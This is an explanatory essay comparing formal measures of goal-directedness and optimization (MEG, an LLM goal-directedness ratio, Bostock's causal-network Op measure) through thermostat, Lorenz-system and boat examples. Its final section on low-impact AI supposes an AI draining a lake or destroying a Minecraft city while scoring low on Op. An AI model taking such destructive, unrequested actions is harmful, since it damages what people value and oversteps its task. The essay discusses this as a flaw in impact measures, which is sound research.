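*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which avoids the scale problem by measuring how well a utility function predicts behaviour rather than how much utility the behaviour produces. MEG draws on Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

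Their main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. An observer suggests a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and works out how a mouse with this goal would behave. A real mouse may be clumsy, so the observer considers every level of competence. For each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves that much expected utility, since anything less random would assume more than the goal implies. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action d in situation s is:

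π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / the sum of the same expression over all actions

E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of taking action d in situation s. The number β represents competence. At 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably. MEG is then:

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log π(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The average is over what the mouse actually does, and n is the number of available actions. The formula compares the best prediction based on the goal with a random guess. If there are several decisions, the observer adds the terms for each one.

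Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = log 2 and an average log probability of −0.50, while a random guess between two directions has −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

This solves the scaling problem. If we double the utilities, the best value of β halves, and the prediction stays the same. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the average log probability for the mouse that always succeeds from −0.13 to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed even though nothing about it had changed.

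However, MEG also stays the same if we multiply the utilities by a negative number, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MEG therefore does not meet the requirement that higher expected utility should score higher. It shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse treats cheese as good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an observer could make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice, but it relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, namely that a system does better than chance at getting what it wants.

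The observer can avoid the triviality problem by defining utilities over results and leaving out the system's own actions. If the actions are included, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the observer still chooses which results count. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. They conclude that such a measure describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and argue that its random movements would be indistinguishable from optimal ones.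 This example is less of a problem, because when every action has equal utility, the only prediction is random movement and MEG is 0. The objection about choosing the goal is harder to answer, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends heavily on which variables the observer considers.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. In the first experiment, the agent's MEG score for the world's actual reward was 2.4 when 10% of its moves were random, 0.20 at 50%, and 0.008 at 90%.

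In the second experiment, the agent behaved optimally, but the researchers made the task easier by adding more goal squares. They measured MEG for the actual reward and also had a neural network search for a utility function that predicted the behaviour better:

| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the utility function the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
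| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the task got easier, because more policies would have done well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. The other score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its path better than the actual reward did, even though the agent had been optimized for the broader goal. With one goal square, the network's function scored lower than the actual reward, which suggests that the search missed the best function.

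Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that measures like MEG confuse an agent's goals with its abilities, since a weak agent may try hard and still fail. They propose this ratio instead:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with its abilities − random performance)

Suppose a language model has to build a tall tower from blocks. Random choices would give a 15 cm tower, its abilities would allow a 17 cm one, and it builds a 16 cm one, so it scores 0.5. Like the formula that the six requirements allow, this score divides a gain over a default by a unit, so it does not depend on the scale. The unit here is the gain the model could have made by using its abilities fully, which the researchers estimate by testing each skill separately. When they tested language models in spring 2025, most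 scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks less carefully when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

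## A local measure of optimization on causal networks, 2022

Each measure so far needs the observer to supply a ranking, a target set, a utility function or a default. In 2022, the researcher J Bostock wrote a four-part series that tried to do without most of these inputs. Bostock looked at whether one part of a system cancels out small changes in another, rather than at which outcomes the system reaches.

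### Four things to leave out

Bostock wanted to define optimization without referring to:

- a null action or the optimizer's absence, because these are poorly defined and different choices give different answers;
- repeated action, because something that acts only once can still be an optimizer;
- uncertainty, because a fully deterministic universe could contain optimizers; or
- absolute time, meaning the state of the whole universe at a given moment.

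Null actions and uncertainty both cause problems for optimization power, as with the tidying robot. The objection to absolute time comes from relativity, which says that observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Bostock hoped to draw a boundary around any region of space and time and ask whether its contents are an optimizer.

### The first attempt

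The first attempt removed only null actions and repeated action. It used a room that can be hot, warm or cold and a thermostat that can be set to high, low or off. At each step, high warms the room by one level, low keeps it at the same level, and off lets it cool by one level. At the same time, the thermostat switches to off if the room was hot, low if it was warm, and high if it was cold.

Suppose the thermostat starts matched to the room, so that cold/high, warm/low and hot/off each have a probability of 1/3. One step later, the room is warm in every case, but the thermostat could still be on any of its three settings. The entropy of the whole system is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

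Bostock then broke the correlation. The room and the thermostat keep their separate probabilities, but the observer pairs their states at random, so all nine combinations are equally likely. A hot room may now have its heating on high. One step later, there are seven possible combinations, two with a probability of 2/9 and five with 1/9, and the entropy is 2.7 bits. The correlation therefore removes 1.1 bits of entropy. This comparison needs no null action, because the thermostat acts in both cases, although in the second its action is unrelated to the temperature.

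A smarter thermostat switches to low one step early, when a cold room is about to become warm or a hot room is about to cool. From the matched start, all three combinations lead to warm/low, so the entropy is 0. From the random pairing, the entropy is 2.2 bits. The difference is this thermostat's score, 2.2 bits, which is about twice the first thermostat's.

These scores depend heavily on the starting probabilities. The first thermostat is a bad one, because unless the system starts at warm/low, the room ends up repeating the same six steps forever: hot, warm, cold, cold, warm, hot. Bostock's next version therefore began one step earlier, with all nine combinations equally likely, and let the system produce its own correlation. The first thermostat now scored 0 and the smarter one scored 1.1 bits. Breaking the correlation adds some entropy immediately, before either part has acted again,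 and subtracting this entropy reduced the smarter thermostat's score to 0.3 bits.

The observer still had to choose a starting distribution. When Bostock narrowed it to approach a single known state, the adjusted score shrank toward zero along with the starting entropy. Continuous temperatures caused another problem, because their entropy depends on the units. A temperature equally likely to be anywhere in a band half a degree Celsius wide has an entropy of −1 bit, but in Fahrenheit the same band is 0.9 degrees wide and the entropy is −0.15 bits. Bostock tried variance instead, but one version of the score fluctuated widely and the other was always zero. Bostock's next version of the score did not use probabilities.

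### Three worlds

Bostock's new measure treats the world as a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The observer selects a group of variables, A, as the possible optimizer. The observer also selects an earlier variable and a later variable outside A, and compares three histories:

- In the actual world, W, nothing is altered.
- In the changed world, X, the earlier variable is slightly different, and everything that depends on it responds, including A.
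- In the frozen world, Y, the earlier variable is different by the same amount, but everything in A keeps the value it had in W.

Comp is the ratio of the two effects on the later variable, m:

Comp = (m in X − m in W) / (m in Y − m in W)

This is the limit of the ratio as the change to the earlier variable shrinks toward zero. Op turns the ratio into a score:

Op = −ln |Comp|

If A's response halves the effect of the change, Comp is 0.5 and Op is about 0.69. If A's response makes no difference, Comp is 1 and Op is 0. If A doubles the effect, Op is about −0.69. Op is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

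Comp is a ratio, so it does not depend on the units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the top and bottom by 1.8, and the two factors cancel. The calculation requires no probabilities, and it works for an optimizer that acts only once. It also does not require absolute time, since the network only has to show which variables affect which.

### A thermostat with unlimited strength

Bostock's first test used a thermostat that can heat or cool a room as quickly as necessary. At each step:

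new thermostat reading = old room temperature − 25

new room temperature = old room temperature − k × old thermostat reading

The number k is the strength of the thermostat's response. Bostock started the room at 35 °C with k = 0.01, ran the model for 1,000 steps, and then repeated the run with the room 0.001 degrees warmer at the start.

In the frozen world, the thermostat repeats what it did in the actual world, so the room stays 0.001 degrees warmer throughout. In the changed world, the thermostat detects the extra warmth and removes about 1% of the remaining difference at each step. After 1,000 steps, the difference is about 0.00000004 degrees, so Op is about 10.1.

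Doubling k to 0.02 raises Op to about 20.6. To see why it roughly doubles, ignore the one-step delay in the thermostat's reading. The fraction of the change left after t steps is then (1 − k)ᵗ, and so:

Op = −t × ln(1 − k) ≈ k × t

This gives about 10 for k = 0.01 and 20 for k = 0.02. The delay accounts for most of the small remaining differences. Doubling the number of steps also doubles Op, so two thermostats must run for the same amount of time to be comparable. If someone wires the thermostat backwards, so that k is −0.01, the difference grows instead and Op is about −9.8.

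Bostock also added large swings in outside temperature, and Op stayed the same. The swings change the room's temperature by the same amount in all three worlds, so they cancel when we subtract one world from another. The 25 °C target cancels too, so a thermostat set to 80 °C would have exactly the same Op, even if the heat melted its case. Bostock later connected high Op with outcomes that are good for the optimizer, but this calculation shows only how strongly a thermostat corrects a change.

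### A thermostat with limited power

A real thermostat controls equipment with a maximum output. In Bostock's second model, the target is again 25 °C, but the room can warm or cool by at most one degree per unit of time. The equipment runs at full power when the temperature is below 24 °C or above 26 °C. Between those temperatures, its output is proportional to the distance from the target.

Suppose the room starts at 40 °C. After 10 units of time, it has cooled to 30 °C. If it had started at 40.001 °C, the equipment would have run at full power just the same, and the room would have reached 30.001 °C. Freezing the thermostat makes no difference, so Comp is 1 and Op is 0. The thermostat begins to reduce the difference only when the room reaches 26 °C. The equations give these results after 10 units of time:

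| Starting temperature | Final temperature | Op |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5 °C | 25.0 °C | 10 |
| 30 °C | 25.0 °C | 6 |
| 35 °C | 25.4 °C | 1 |
| 40 °C | 30.0 °C | 0 |

Op measures how a system's response changes when its circumstances change slightly, not how much work the system does. The thermostat therefore scores highest where it does almost no work, and scores 0 where it removes the most heat. From a start of 40 °C, a working thermostat and one stuck at full cooling both score 0 after 10 units of time. Their scores would differ after 20 units, because the working thermostat would by then have spent some time within the narrow range.

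Bostock got a more intuitive result by integrating 1 − Comp over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 °C. In the frozen world, temperatures that start 40 degrees apart stay 40 degrees apart. With a working thermostat, a room that starts at 5 °C reaches 15 °C, and one that starts at 45 °C reaches 35 °C. The range shrinks from 40 degrees to 20, and the integral is the difference, 20. In general, the thermostat moves each end of the range inward by p × t, where p is its maximum power and t is the time, so the integral is 2pt.

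Bostock's simulation gave 19.961. Halving the width of the range around the target gave 19.611, and halving the thermostat's power instead gave 9.980. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the power. The total stays the same if the observer includes more extreme starting temperatures, because Comp is 1 for all of them.

Subtracting the final range of temperatures from the initial one would have given the same number here, but it treats a degree at the start as equivalent to a degree at the end, which doesn't always make sense. For example, the shape of a basin squeezes water together as it runs into the plughole. Comp compares two changes at the same later point, so any squeezing that happens without A's response affects both.

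### What freezing an optimizer means

The frozen world resembles an established idea in causal inference, the study of how to measure causes and effects. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may also affect the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, a researcher could hold everyone's aspirin at a fixed dose, which gives what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. The researcher could instead hold each patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug, which gives the natural direct effect.

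The frozen world holds A at the value it takes in the actual world, so Comp is the total effect of a small change divided by its natural direct effect. This lets Bostock avoid choosing a null action. Using the controlled direct effect instead would require someone to choose the value at which to hold A.

Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. For this patient, the natural direct effect is zero, because holding the aspirin at its untreated level stops the drug from working. A ratio like Comp would divide by zero here. The closer the natural direct effect gets to zero, the further Op falls below zero, because the patient's response produces nearly all of the effect.

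Natural direct effects are hard to measure in people because a researcher would need to observe the same patient with and without treatment. They are easier to measure in machines. For example, an engineer can record what a thermostat did yesterday and play it back today, if the weather and all other conditions can be repeated. In most other cases, an observer would need an accurate model of the system to calculate Op.

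### Earlier counterexamples

Op handles several cases that were difficult for other definitions. A room with a broken boiler cools to the outdoor temperature, but freezing the thermostat doesn't change this, so the thermostat scores 0. If the boiler works, Op separates the thermostat's contribution from ordinary cooling. Suppose heat loss removes 2% of a temperature difference at each step and the thermostat removes another 1%. After 100 steps, Op is about 1, all of it due to the thermostat.

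By this measure, Filan's liver does not optimize his bank balance. His liver would work the same way if he had slightly more money, unless he spent it on alcohol. His main thermostat does count as optimizing the temperature, even though a spare would take over if it stopped. Freezing the main thermostat leaves it running on its old readings, so the spare stays off.

However, the results depend on how the observer draws the network. Someone could treat the heat flowing out through the walls as a separate variable, A. A slightly warmer room stays warmer if this flow is frozen at its old values, but loses the extra heat if the flow can respond. The flow therefore has a positive Op, and ordinary cooling counts as an optimizer again. Bostock suggested that the boundary around A might follow natural divisions in the network, an idea Wentworth had studied, but did not require this.

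### Feedback that arrives late

Control engineers use a ratio much like Comp. Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, divides a system's response to a disturbance with feedback by its response without feedback. For a simple controller, this equals:

1 / (1 + loop gain)

The loop gain is how much correction the feedback produces per unit of error. A loop gain of 9 reduces the disturbance to a tenth of its size, which corresponds to an Op of ln 10, or about 2.3.

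Engineers calculate this ratio separately for each frequency, because a controller that reduces slow disturbances may amplify fast ones. A fast disturbance may reverse before the correction arrives, so the correction adds to it. A single value of Op describes the response to one small change and may not show this difference between frequencies.

Bostock's simple thermostat also responds late, because it acts on the previous step's temperature. A larger k therefore does not always give a higher score. Over a long run, Op rises by about 0.69 per step when k is 0.25, but by only about 0.35 when k is 0.5, because the thermostat overshoots. If k is greater than 1, the swings grow and Op eventually becomes negative.

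Standard causal diagrams don't allow loops, as Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, but a thermostat and a room affect each other continually. Bostock avoids a loop by treating the temperature at each step as a separate variable. The room at step 5 affects the thermostat at step 6, which affects the room at step 7, so no variable affects itself.

Weinberger argues that people misunderstand what control systems do. In Weinberger's view, the function of the Watt governor on a steam engine is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the work than as keeping the engine's speed constant. When someone attaches another loom, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. The speed has to drop because it determines the angle of the governor's arms, which controls the steam. At the original speed, the arms would return to their original angle and could not let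 in the extra steam.

Op can be positive or negative for the same governor, depending on which effect the observer measures. If the observer measures how a slightly heavier load affects the engine's speed, Op is positive, because the engine would keep slowing down with the governor frozen, and the working governor greatly reduces that effect. If the observer measures how the load affects the steam supply, Op is minus infinity, because the supply would not change at all with the governor frozen, so the denominator of the ratio is zero. The governor keeps the speed nearly steady by varying the steam supply. Weinberger notes that body temperature and blood pressure also vary to meet an organism's changing energy needs, so an observer who measured only one of these could easily mistake regulation for a failure to regulate.

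### The Lorenz system

Bostock next tried the measure on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz developed in 1963 as a simplified model of moving air. It has no obvious optimizer. With Bostock's letters for the variables, the equations are:

da/dt = σ(b − a)

db/dt = a(ρ − c) − b

dc/dt = ab − βc

Each equation gives the rate at which one variable changes. Bostock set σ to 10 and β to 8/3, and tried two values of ρ. When ρ is 0.8, all three variables approach zero from any starting point. When ρ is 28, the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow rapidly.

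With ρ at 0.8, Bostock treated a as the possible optimizer and slightly changed the starting value of b. The system returned to zero, but Op was negative for the later values of both b and c. For b, this is because the response of a slows its return. Close to zero, b shrinks by itself, but a higher b also raises a, which in turn raises b. After 5 units of time, about 37% of the change in b remains if a can respond, compared with about 0.7% if a is frozen, so Op for b is about −4.

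Flint's definition would count this as an optimizing system, since it has a small target and a large basin of attraction. Bostock considered the negative score an important success for the measure, because a whole system can settle without any part making another part settle. In this example, b would settle faster if a did not respond to it.

Changing the starting value of c caused a different problem. For a short time, c was higher than in the actual world in one of the altered worlds and lower in the other. This made Comp negative, so its logarithm was not a real number. Taking the absolute value, as in the formula for Op above, gives a real number but hides the change of direction.

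The simple thermostat shows what can go wrong. Suppose k is 0.5 and the room starts 0.001 degrees warmer. After three steps, the thermostat has removed the whole difference, so Comp is 0 and Op is infinite. One step later, the room is 0.00025 degrees too cool and Op is about 1.4. Op was infinite at step 3 only because the temperature happened to be crossing its original path as the thermostat overshot.

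With ρ at 28, Op fluctuated wildly but tended to become more negative over time. The trend follows from the equations, because if a is frozen, any difference in b and c together shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ, even in the chaotic system. The difference grows only if a can respond. As it shrinks in the frozen world, it also moves back and forth between b and c. Whenever the difference in one of them passes through zero, Comp divides by a number close to zero and Op drops sharply.

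Bostock then froze a for only the first 10 units of time and let it respond normally afterwards. As Bostock had expected, Op stopped drifting downward, because A now had only a limited time to affect b and c. After that time, differences grow at similar rates in the changed and frozen worlds, so the ratio between them has no overall trend.

Chaos also makes it unclear whether Comp has a definite value. Bostock repeated the calculation with starting changes of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ and mostly got the same answer, which suggests that it does. But in a chaotic system, any fixed starting change eventually grows as large as the system's normal movement, so a longer run needs a smaller starting change. The measure remains well defined, but an observer who cannot make or detect such tiny changes would have trouble using it.

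### From single histories to probabilities

Op describes one exact history, but an observer is often uncertain about the starting state. *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions*, a short follow-up from March 2024, tries to bring probabilities back into the measure. In its example, an agent observes a past value P and moves the future value F 80% of the way toward zero:

A = −0.8P

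F = P + A = 0.2P

If someone changes P by 1, F changes by 0.2. With the agent frozen, F changes by 1. Comp is therefore 0.2, and Op is ln 5, or about 1.61.

If P follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then F has standard deviation 0.2σ. To represent an agent that doesn't respond to P, the follow-up splits P into two independent copies with the same distribution. The first copy affects F directly, and the agent sees only the second. This is similar to Bostock's first attempt, in which the thermostat's setting was unrelated to the temperature of its room.

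The score is the difference between the entropy of F with the split and its entropy without it. The entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, which cancels out in the subtraction. With the split, the agent adds its own random variation to F, so the variance is σ² + 0.64σ² and the standard deviation is about 1.28σ. The score is:

ln(1.28σ / 0.2σ) ≈ 1.86

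This is higher than 1.61 because it counts the variation in P twice, once directly and once through the agent. The follow-up corrects this by fixing the copy that the agent sees, calculating the entropy of F, and averaging the result over that copy's values. Fixing the copy also fixes the agent's action, so F has a standard deviation of σ. The score is then ln(σ / 0.2σ), or ln 5, which agrees with the original measure.

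The agreement is encouraging, but this case is easy because the effect is the same everywhere and both distributions are normal. The follow-up leaves open whether the extension is valid in general, and the extension cannot handle an agent with several sets of arrows going in and out. A thermostat takes a reading at every step, and each reading depends partly on its earlier actions, so the observer cannot give it one independent copy of the past. The extension works for an agent that acts once, but it does not yet cover the thermostats that Bostock used to develop the measure.

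## Are regions of high optimization local optima? The claim of 2023

In October 2023, after a long break from the subject, Bostock suggested that Op might show which outcomes an optimizer values. A "world" here means one complete history of a causal network, with a value for every variable. Bostock claimed that worlds in which Op is large "tend to be" good for the optimizer. They seem to be local optima of a utility function, or at least to lie on a local Pareto frontier, and the optimizer in them is knowledgeable, powerful and "in control". (Bostock actually wrote "local minimal", presumably by mistake, since a minimum of utility would be bad for the optimizer.)

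Bostock offered this as an observation about simple systems and gave no proof. The claim also does not distinguish the three meanings of "good": benefit, control, and a high rank in the optimizer's ordering. The Pareto frontier matters only with several goals, but one goal is enough to test whether high Op indicates a local optimum.

### The evidence from the thermostat

The best support for the claim comes from Bostock's thermostat with limited power. Its Op is highest when the room starts close to the 25 °C target, and these are the starting temperatures we would expect the thermostat to prefer if it had preferences.

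Bostock also related Op to knowledge and power. A thermostat must detect a temperature change before correcting it, and it can correct more with stronger equipment. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's values from its competence, and Bostock took results of this kind as a reason to measure the two together.

Bostock's most precise suggestion was that Op looks like the second derivative of the utility function, at least where the optimizer's power and knowledge are roughly constant. This fits poorly with the claim about local optima, because a curve can bend sharply far from its peak.

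### Op as curvature

In a simple model, the definition of Op leads to a formula connecting Op to utility. Bostock did not derive this formula or report the results below, which are calculations from that definition.

Suppose an outcome m is the sum of a disturbance n and an action a:

m = n + a

In a heated room, n could be how far the weather would push the temperature from its target, and a could be the change that the heating makes. The optimizer observes n and chooses a to maximize V(m) − C(a), where V is the value of the outcome and C is the cost of the action. At the best action, a little more effort adds as much value as it costs:

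V′(m) = C′(a)

Now increase the disturbance by a tiny amount, dn. The action changes by da and the outcome by dm, where dm = dn + da. The two sides of the equation above must stay equal, so:

V″ × dm = C″ × da = C″ × (dm − dn)

Rearranging this gives the effect of the disturbance when the optimizer can respond:

dm/dn = 1 / (1 − V″/C″)

If we freeze the action, the outcome changes by exactly as much as the disturbance, so dm/dn is 1. Comp is therefore the expression above, and:

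Op = ln(1 − V″/C″)

V″ is negative where the value curve bends downward, as it does at a rounded peak. C″ measures how quickly the burden of each extra unit of effort grows. Comp has the same form as the control engineers' ratio, 1 / (1 + loop gain), with −V″/C″ as the loop gain.

When V″/C″ is small, Op is approximately −V″/C″. So Bostock was right about the second derivative, apart from the sign and the logarithm, as long as C″ stays the same. But neither V nor V′ appears in the formula, so two outcomes can have the same Op even if one is much better than the other.

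### Four goals

The first example is an optimizer with V = −2m² and C = a²/2, whose best outcome is m = 0. V″ is −4 and C″ is 1 everywhere, so Op is always ln 5, or about 1.61. The optimizer removes 80% of any disturbance, but the remaining 20% of a large one can still be very bad. Lecture notes from the University of Padua (2016) make the same point for feedback systems. The error is the disturbance multiplied by the system's sensitivity, so a large enough disturbance causes a large error even when the sensitivity is low.

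If V is −m⁴ instead, with the same cost, Op is lowest at the best outcome, m = 0, because V″ is −12m², which is 0 there. With no disturbance, the optimizer does nothing and has an Op of 0. When n is 5, it chooses a = −4, which leaves m = 1, so V″ is −12 and Op is ln 13, or about 2.56. Similarly, a person might ignore a slight draught but shut the window when the room gets cold.

| Value of the outcome | Disturbance | Outcome | Value minus cost | Op |
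|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2m² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| −2m² | 5 | 1 | −10 | 1.61 |
| −2m² | 50 | 10 | −1,000 | 1.61 |
| −m⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −m⁴ | 5 | 1 | −9 | 2.56 |
| −m⁴ | 34 | 2 | −528 | 3.89 |

An optimizer can also steer constantly and have an Op of 0. Suppose V = m, with no penalty for the action, and a must lie between −1 and 1. The optimizer always chooses 1, much like a cyclist who wants to go as fast as possible and pedals as hard as they can whatever the wind. A slightly stronger tailwind adds the same speed whether or not we freeze the pedalling, so Comp is 1 and Op is 0. But if the cyclist had eight levels of effort, all equally likely by default, always choosing the highest would give an optimization power of 3 bits.

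Abram Demski made a similar objection in a discussion of *nostalgebraist* (Kaj_Sotala, 2020), a post about an essay by the blogger of that name. Another participant had proposed that optimization occurs wherever there is a feedback loop. Demski replied that if this meant negative feedback, all optimization would be a kind of homeostasis, which leaves out goals of the form "more is better". Demski also said that an agent might steer toward a distant goal by following a fixed policy, without any simple feedback loop. Yudkowsky's definition would still count this agent as an optimizer.

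Finally, suppose V = m²/2 and C = a². V″ is 1 and C″ is 2, so Op is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. This could describe a skier heading for a tree, where m is the skier's sideways distance from it. The skier wants to be far from the tree but does not mind which side they pass it on. If they start one metre to the left, they move another metre to the left, which doubles their distance from the tree. The skier successfully pursues a goal, but Op is negative.

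A negative Op does not indicate a goal either. Demski gave the example of a planet where snow reflects sunlight, cooling the planet and causing more snow. The snow amplifies a small drop in temperature much as the skier amplifies a small difference in position, but nothing is trying to cool the planet.

A single value curve can show several of these effects. The function f(x) = −3x⁴ + 16x³ − 18x² has a low peak at 0, a dip at 1 and a high peak at 3. If an optimizer values outcomes by this function and its actions cost 50a², then:

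| Outcome | Value | Op |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (low peak) | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 (dip) | −5 | −0.27 |
| 3 (high peak) | 27 | 0.54 |
| 4 (far down the slope) | −32 | 1.19 |

Op is positive at both peaks and negative in the dip, as we would expect from Bostock's claim. But it is highest at 4, the worst outcome in the table, because the curve bends more sharply there than at either peak.

### When high Op does mark a good outcome

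Whether a world is a local optimum depends on which worlds we treat as its neighbours. If the neighbours are the worlds the optimizer could have reached by acting slightly differently, every world in these calculations is a local optimum, because the optimizer always chooses its best action. This holds even when Op is 0 or negative, so it doesn't depend on Op being high.

If the neighbours are worlds with slightly different disturbances, the claim is false in general. The optimizer with V = −2m² gets −10 when the disturbance is 5 and would get about −9.6 with a disturbance of 4.9, so it is not at a local optimum, even though its Op is the same as with no disturbance.

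The reverse claim, that local optima are regions of high optimization, is closer to the truth. If the value curve bends downward at its peak, Op is positive there, provided the optimizer can detect the disturbance and is free to respond. If the peak is very flat, as with −m⁴, Op can be 0. High Op identifies the peak only if the curve bends most sharply there, relative to the cost of action.

The thermostat with limited power fits the claim because it runs out of power far from its target. Suppose a simple regulator has V = −m²/2 and C = a²/2, but a must stay between −1 and 1. For disturbances smaller than 2, it removes half the disturbance and its Op is ln 2. For larger disturbances, a stays at its limit and Op is 0. Most real regulators have a maximum output, so Bostock's observation probably applies to many of them in this limited sense. High Op shows that the disturbance is within the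 range the regulator can handle, but within that range Op need not be highest at the best outcome.

An optimizer with unlimited power would make the same choices as the regulator, and have the same Op, if its V followed −m²/2 near the target but became a straight line once the error passed 1. So we can't tell from Op whether the regulator is too weak to respond more strongly to a large error or has no reason to.

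Bostock's claim also works better if we hold the goal and the disturbance fixed and vary only the cost of action. With V = −2m² and a disturbance of 5, the results are:

- if actions cost 2a², Op is 0.69 and the optimizer gets −25;
- if they cost a²/2, Op is 1.61 and it gets −10; and
- if they cost a²/8, Op is 2.83 and it gets about −2.9.

In this example, cheaper actions raise both Op and the optimizer's results. A defender of the claim could therefore say that Op should be used to compare optimizers facing the same problem, not one optimizer across different problems. This defence is reasonable, but it requires the observer to know that the goals and disturbances are the same.

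### A utility function for every stable thermostat

Bostock claimed only that high-Op worlds are optima of "a" utility function, which is much easier to satisfy than a claim about a specific one. Control engineers have studied a similar question, called inverse optimality. They start with a way of controlling a system and look for a cost that it minimizes, rather than starting with the cost and looking for the best way to control the system. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) traces the idea to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked whether every feedback rule that stabilizes a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost.

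*Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, for linear systems that change in discrete steps, any feedback rule that makes the system settle minimizes some quadratic cost. The cost is zero when both the error and the action are zero, and positive otherwise.

For example, let x be a room's distance from its target temperature and u the change made by the thermostat, so that the next error is x + u. A thermostat that always removes half the error minimizes the total of:

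x² + 2u²

Now consider a badly adjusted thermostat that changes the temperature by one and a half times the error. A room that is 1 °C too warm becomes 0.5 °C too cold, then 0.25 °C too warm, and so on. This thermostat minimizes the total of:

4.5x² + 4xu + u²

The middle term lowers the cost whenever the thermostat pushes against the error, so it rewards overreaction. After one step, both thermostats have halved the size of the error, so both have an Op of about 0.69, even though the second has overshot.

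If a linear thermostat settles at its set point, an observer can therefore find a utility function that peaks there. Mirkin, in *Control Theory*, tells students that "every controller is optimal with respect to some cost function", but that not every optimal controller makes sense. The set point also doesn't have to benefit the thermostat, as the sauna thermostat shows.

### Control and welfare in a leaking boat

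Suppose a person is bailing out a leaking boat. They remove water at a rate of 20% of the water in the boat per minute, up to 15 litres a minute. If 2 litres leak in each minute, the water settles at 10 litres, where the person removes water as fast as it leaks in.

Now a wave adds one more litre. After 10 minutes of bailing, only about 0.14 litres of the extra water remain. If the person had repeated exactly the bailing they would have done without the wave, the whole extra litre would still be there. Op is therefore 2. A worse leak does not change this, as long as the person can keep up:

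| Situation | Water in the boat | Op after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No leak; the person reads and ignores a litre of spray | Almost none | 0 |
| Leak of 2 litres a minute | 10 litres | 2 |
| Leak of 10 litres a minute | 50 litres | 2 |
| Leak of 20 litres a minute | Rising by 5 litres a minute | 0 |

Op is 0 both for the person reading in a dry boat and for the person whose boat is about to sink. It is higher for someone working hard to keep a bad situation from getting worse. That person has more control over the water than the person in the sinking boat, but would presumably rather be reading in the dry boat.

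Given that the boat leaks, it is better to be able to bail. But an observer who knows only that Op is high cannot tell whether the person is protecting a good situation or coping with a bad one. The control that Op measures is also narrow. High Op shows that the person responds effectively to a small change in the water level, but not that they could cope with a large wave or have noticed the storm coming.

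### Low-impact AI

Bostock suggested using Op to design low-impact AI systems, which avoid changing the world more than necessary. Existing methods usually penalize departures from a baseline, which is often what would have happened if the AI had taken no action (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*).

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) discusses which baseline to use when penalizing an AI for changing the world. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the AI may be penalized for changes it did not cause. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, it may be penalized repeatedly for a single action. The article therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoids the repeated penalties and ensures that an AI that does nothing is not penalized.

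Op needs no such baseline, which makes it attractive to a designer who does not want to define "doing nothing". However, low Op does not mean low impact. An AI that drains a lake can have an Op of 0 with respect to rainfall if it acts the same way whether or not it rains. A thermostat that keeps a room steady with tiny adjustments can have a very high Op. A limit on Op would restrict the thermostat and allow the AI to drain the lake.

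Marklund and colleagues' own example shows another difficulty. In the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks in a three-dimensional grid, a human player builds a city before an AI joins the game. With a billion cells and 440 types of block, most possible arrangements contain nothing a person would recognise as a city. In one very simple arrangement, every cell contains air and the city is gone.

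Suppose an AI destroys a city by writing "air" into every cell without checking what is there. Adding one more block beforehand would not change the result, whether or not we froze the AI's actions. Comp is then 0 divided by 0, so Op is undefined. Now suppose the AI destroys the same city by looking for blocks and breaking each one it finds. The extra block would survive if we froze the AI's actions, so Comp is 0 and Op is infinite.

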